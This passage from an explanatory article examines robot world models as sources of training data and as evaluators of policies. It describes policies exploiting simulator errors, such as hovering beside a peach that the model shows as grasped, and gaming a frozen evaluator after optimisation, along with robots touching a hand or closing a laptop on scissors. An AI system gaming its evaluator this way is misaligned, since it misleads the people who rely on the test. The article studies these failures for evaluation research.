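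Bad demonstrations may explain only part of the drop. If the training sets were all the same size, the 50% set had half as many good demonstrations as a set with no bad ones. Training a policy on only those good demonstrations would show how much of the drop the bad ones caused.

The masking comparison tests a step that comes before the world model is fine-tuned. The researchers blank out everything in the simulated images except the arm and the objects it handles, so that the model learns the interaction but not the simulator's artificial background. Without this step, the videos were distorted and the policies almost never succeeded. A replay check couldn't repair such data, because it tests only the commands, not the images the policy has to learn from.

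The replay check also isn't fully independent of the world model, which was fine-tuned on trajectories from the same simulator. If the simulated drawer slides too easily, the world model may learn to generate pushes that are too gentle, and these will pass the replay check. Such errors didn't ruin these tasks in tests on the real arm, but policies trained on verified data still scored about 10 points below those trained on real demonstrations. Adding a few real demonstrations to the verified data brought the averages to 53% and 66%, level with the policies trained on 50 real demonstrations.

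Adding more generated data eventually helps less, even when the data is verified. On two drawer tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that success rose with the number of generated trajectories but began to level off at about 150. One possible reason is that the world model had learned each task from only 100 to 150 simulated trajectories. A filter can remove bad variations on those trajectories, but it can't add movements the model never generates.

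In the VeriTouch experiments, success was still rising at the largest amount of generated data tested. $\mathcal{N}_0$-VTLA reached a 67% success rate with four times as many generated demonstrations as real ones, compared with 33% with real data alone. But that was only 100 to 200 generated demonstrations per task, so the two results don't conflict, and success could plateau just beyond the tested range.

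## Can a world model be trusted to test the policy it trained?

A world model can't be trusted on its own to test a policy it trained, because the policy may have learned behaviour that the model wrongly shows as a success, and the test can repeat that error. World models do often rank policies trained on real data in roughly the right order, so they can help developers choose which policies to try on a robot.

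### How shared errors reverse a ranking

If a policy has learned to exploit the sticking peach, a test in the same world model counts its hovering as a success. Let $f$ be the policy's real failure rate and $h$ the share of those failures that the world model shows as successes. If the model makes no other errors, the policy's score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - f(1-h).$$

Now compare two policies.

| Policy | Real failure rate | Failures shown as successes | Score in the world model | Real success rate |
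|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Half | 80% | 60% |
| B | 30% | A fifth | 76% | 70% |

Policy B scores 10 points higher on the robot but 4 points lower in the world model. Generating more trials would make the world model's scores more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

The ranking is wrong because $h$ differs between the policies. If the model showed half of each policy's failures as successes, A would score 80% and B 85%, which are both too high but in the right order. If $h$ is 20% for B, A scores higher than B once $h$ for A exceeds 40%. Such a difference is likely if A practised inside the world model and B learned from real demonstrations, because practice rewards A for failures that the model shows as successes.

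A learned judge that selects the training videos and later grades the test can also accept the same false successes both times. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking simulated tests against paired real outcomes and recalibrating after any change to the evaluator.

### How well do simulated rankings match real ones?

Developers have a strong reason to test policies in a world model, because testing on real robots takes a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 robot trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports reproducing a real-world comparison of eight policies in a world model using 100 hours on one GPU, and its ranking closely matched the real one.

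Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared simulated tests with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The researchers fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, to produce four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in this simulator, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second episode succeeded. The simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real rates.

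The researchers also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then recreated similar scenes in the real world. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar object most. Across these conditions, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. All the policies had learned from real demonstrations, so the study doesn't test whether a world model can reliably evaluate a policy it trained.

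Newer studies report correlations ranging from near-perfect to negative. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* tested six policies in its world model, HF-WM. *ProWorld* (2026) compared three world models on 12 combinations of policy and task. *PrimeSim* (2026) used eight policies, with a physics simulator as the reference. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models, and the table includes the best and worst.

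| World model | Policies tested | Reference | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 | Real robots | 0.98 |
| ProWorld | 12 policy–task pairs | Real robots | 0.95 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | The same 12 pairs | Real robots | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | The same 12 pairs | Real robots | 0.33 |
| PrimeSim | 8 | Physics simulator | 0.99 |
| DW05 | 5 on each of 20 tasks | Physics simulator | 0.60 |
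| DreamDojo | 5 on each of 20 tasks | Physics simulator | −0.31 |

Differences between the tests explain part of this range. HF-WM received the commands that each policy had issued in the real trial, so the policies never reacted to generated images. In the ProWorld test the policies did react to them, but the correlation pools results from different tasks. If every policy does well on an easy task and badly on a hard one, a pooled correlation can be high even when the world model's scores don't distinguish between two policies on the same task.

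Zhang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the correlation within each task and then averaging. Five policies per task is few, but chance doesn't explain the low values, because a second run of the physics simulator correlated with the first at 0.94. The highest figures in the table come from the groups that built the models.

Ma and colleagues found that a world model's usefulness for testing depends more on following commands accurately over long rollouts than on short-term realism. They had people grade rollouts from 0 to 3, with a flawed video of the right outcome scoring above a clean video of the wrong one. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised the average correlation with real results from 0.60 to 0.89 by adding supervision on the physical state. Because training choices can make this much difference, a good result for one version of a world model is weak evidence about the next.

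### Why a good ranking can come with wrong success rates

A world model can rank policies correctly and still be unfit for deciding whether one is good enough to deploy. The line that *ProWorld* fits to its results, with $p$ as the real success rate in percent, is

$$\text{score} = 0.82\,p + 10.5.$$

On this line, a policy that always fails scores about 10%, one that succeeds half the time scores about 52%, and one that always succeeds scores about 93%. The line rises, so policies that succeed more often also score higher. Before the developers added failures to the training data, a policy that always failed would have scored about 18%.

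This fits the success bias seen in WorldOracle and *MiraBench*. *DreamTrue* (2026) also found that its baseline world model turned failed grasps into completed tasks, mostly for policies with low success rates. Further training on action consequences cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator.

No single correction works for every world model, because some underestimate a policy's real performance and others overestimate it. The Veo simulator's scores were too low, whereas *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports scores slightly above the real ones. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they really were, though it had only five real trials per policy and task.

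A high correlation can also hide a mistake at the top of the ranking, where it matters most. In the PrimeSim study, a comparison world model had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three strongest policies. These policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the physics simulator, but about 67%, 69% and 67% in the world model. The best policy scored slightly below the other two, so a developer using this model to choose a policy would have passed over it.

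### What happens after training against the test

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested policies before and after optimising them against a world model. They start from a simple identity. Let $J$ be a policy's real score, $\hat J$ its score in the world model, and $e = J - \hat J$ the difference. For policies A and B,

$$J_A - J_B = (\hat J_A - \hat J_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

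An error that affects both policies equally cancels out. In the earlier example, the simulated gap is +4 points, and the errors are −20 for A and −6 for B. The real gap is therefore $4 - 20 + 6 = -10$.

Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies for a simulated running cheetah and 45 for a simulated walker, with a physics simulator standing in for the real environment. A world model fitted to the same environments ranked about 98% of the pairs of cheetah policies and 90% of the pairs of walker policies in the right order.

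They then trained ten policies from each group for 500 more steps against the frozen world model. Afterwards, the world model's comparisons were wrong in 30% of cases for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. One cheetah policy's real score fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the world model rose from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, the cheetah policies lost 22 points in the real environment and 5 in the world model, while the walker policies lost 29 and 17.

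Since the average score inside the model also fell, these policies weren't generally learning to earn false rewards. Instead, the model's scores understated how much the policies had worsened. The percentages are based on only ten policies per task, and the experiment used simple simulated bodies, so it can't show how often the same thing happens with robots and generated video. But it does show that a good ranking before training can be misleading afterwards.

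Having more policies to choose from can make the world model's choice worse even without this extra training. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidate walkers from 8 to 32, the normalised loss from choosing the policy the world model ranked highest, instead of the best policy, rose from 0.047 to 0.083. For the cheetah, the loss was tiny with either number of candidates.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator. Wang and colleagues recommend testing simulators under heavy optimisation to find such exploits. For example, a robotics team could train a policy to score as high as possible in the world model, then run it on the robot. If the robot hovers beside a peach instead of picking it up, the team has found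 an error that a test with ordinary policies might have missed.

### Dangerous cases are harder to test

A world model that ranks policies correctly in ordinary scenes may miss the conditions in which they fail. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes in an object's position, orientation or size that sharply changed a policy's success rate in a physics simulator. They found 60 such changes in one set of tasks and tested the same policies on them in seven world models. In 95% of the 420 comparisons, the success rate changed less in the world model than in the simulator.

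In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. A developer relying on any of them would have greatly underestimated how much the turn hurt the policy.

Testing a policy in a world model can also point to the wrong cause of failure. On a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of episodes and failed to place a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, those figures were 6% and 46%. Developers relying on DreamDojo's results might collect more demonstrations of placing blocks when the policy mainly needs practice at grasping them.

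Generated tests can still reveal hazards too dangerous to search for on a real robot. In the Veo study, the researchers asked the simulated robot to grab a red block near a person's hand, and its gripper touched the hand. When they asked it to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying inside. They repeated these scenarios with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

This confirms that the simulator can find real hazards. To learn how many it misses, the researchers would also have to test scenes that the simulator predicted to be safe. The Veo team reports that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Such errors could hide real hazards as well as create false alarms.

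### Testing self-driving cars on generated roads

Self-driving companies face the same problem with events that are rare or dangerous on real roads. Waymo (2026) describes a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive environments. The model produces camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Engineers can change the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or generate events such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

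Waymo says its driving system masters complex situations in virtual worlds before meeting them on public roads, and that simulating rare events creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. If the same generated scenes are used for both training and testing, errors in those scenes can hide the system's failures. For example, if generated lorries always brake in time, a car could learn to pull out too close in front of them and still pass the test.

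Waymo can check its world model against recordings from its cars, which have driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. A direct check would start the model from a recorded moment, give it the car's recorded steering and braking, and compare the generated traffic with the real traffic. Other drivers don't always react the same way, so the comparison would need many drives to show whether generated lorries brake as often and as hard as real ones. Waymo's announcement includes no such comparison. The trade publication Martechvibe also noted that the announcement had no benchmark comparisons or independent validation data.

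Even if the simulation matched recordings of real drives well, that would check it only for the choices the car made. Waymo uses its world model to test whether a car that yielded could safely have continued, but no recording shows what would have happened. The company says its model stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where methods that only reconstruct the scene break down. But a realistic scene can still show another driver reacting wrongly. For rare events, such as an elephant in the road, there may be no recordings to compare with the simulation.

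Wayve, a British self-driving company, presents its GAIA-3 world model as a tool for safety and evaluation. The Veo team cites it as an example of how edited scenes can help evaluate safety, but didn't test it against logged drives. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* explains that OmniDreams, by contrast, generates only what the sensors observe, while a conventional simulator controls the traffic and physics. The learned model can still draw a lorry badly, but it doesn't control whether the lorry brakes.

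### What robot benchmarks leave out

Standard benchmarks rarely show whether world models improve robots. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks published since 2017. Of these, 113 run a policy and score its success, and 43 score predictions without acting on them. Only four turn predictions into actions and execute them: WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena.

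A benchmark that measures the benefit of prediction would have to compare a policy that acts directly with one that predicts first, on the same tasks. Jena and colleagues found that 11 benchmarks compare these model families explicitly and another 11 do so partially. The remaining 138 accept any kind of model and don't compare the families. None of the four benchmarks that evaluate executed actions compares the families head-to-head on each capability, such as handling hidden objects.

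The survey's count of 11 may be too high. Its definition requires a benchmark to run a VLA, but at least six of the 11 date from 2019 to 2022, before the term came into use in 2023. These older benchmarks include tests of physical and causal reasoning that have little in common with a robot task such as picking fruit. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score for video quality, or for a policy tested alone, whether training on a world model's output was worthwhile.

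### Physics reconstructions and real trials

A separate physics simulation can catch errors that the policy and the world model share. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes rebuilding a real task as an interactive simulation from recordings of the robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations. Engineers can then vary the lighting, clutter, camera position and physics. In one example, the real and simulated robots execute the same commands to pack a box, and the results match closely.

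World Labs says that tests in these simulations predict which policies do better on hardware and where they fail, but this is a company's claim about its own product. The method is also less independent than a hand-built simulator because World Labs combines physics with environments generated by world models, and also trains policies in the simulations. A policy trained and tested in the same simulation could exploit that simulation's errors, as it could in a video model.

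The separate simulator can make errors, as long as they don't favour the policy trained in the world model. Suppose policy A really succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 70%, and the simulator shows a quarter of each policy's failures as successes. A then scores 70% and B scores 77.5%, so the simulator still ranks them correctly. When its results disagree with the world model's, the developers know which policies to compare on the robot.

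But every new task needs a reconstruction. The Veo team notes matching a simulator's images to reality can take months of expert work, and World Labs says an object's weight and friction may be uncertain.

Real trials that developers keep out of training avoid these modelling errors, but they take time. A team would need about 360 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B at the usual 5% significance level. At the rate of 100 hours for 2,500 trials, or 2.4 minutes per trial, these 720 trials would take about 29 hours of human work.

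Ariq and Ahmad tried using real trials only to correct the world model's scores, which could reduce the number of trials needed. They ran both policies from the same starting conditions in the world model and the real environment, then added the average difference between the model's scoring errors for the two policies to the simulated gap, as in the identity above. Matching the starting conditions barely helped, because the policies soon produced different movements and different errors. With eight real trials per comparison, the method certified a winner in only 13% of cheetah decisions and no walker decisions. For the walker, it chose better policies than a method without the world model with two or four real trials per comparison, but worse ones with eight.

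Rare failures take much longer to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crushes a peach in fewer than 1% of attempts, a team would need about 300 trials without a crushed peach, or 12 hours of work. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 such trials, or 120 hours.
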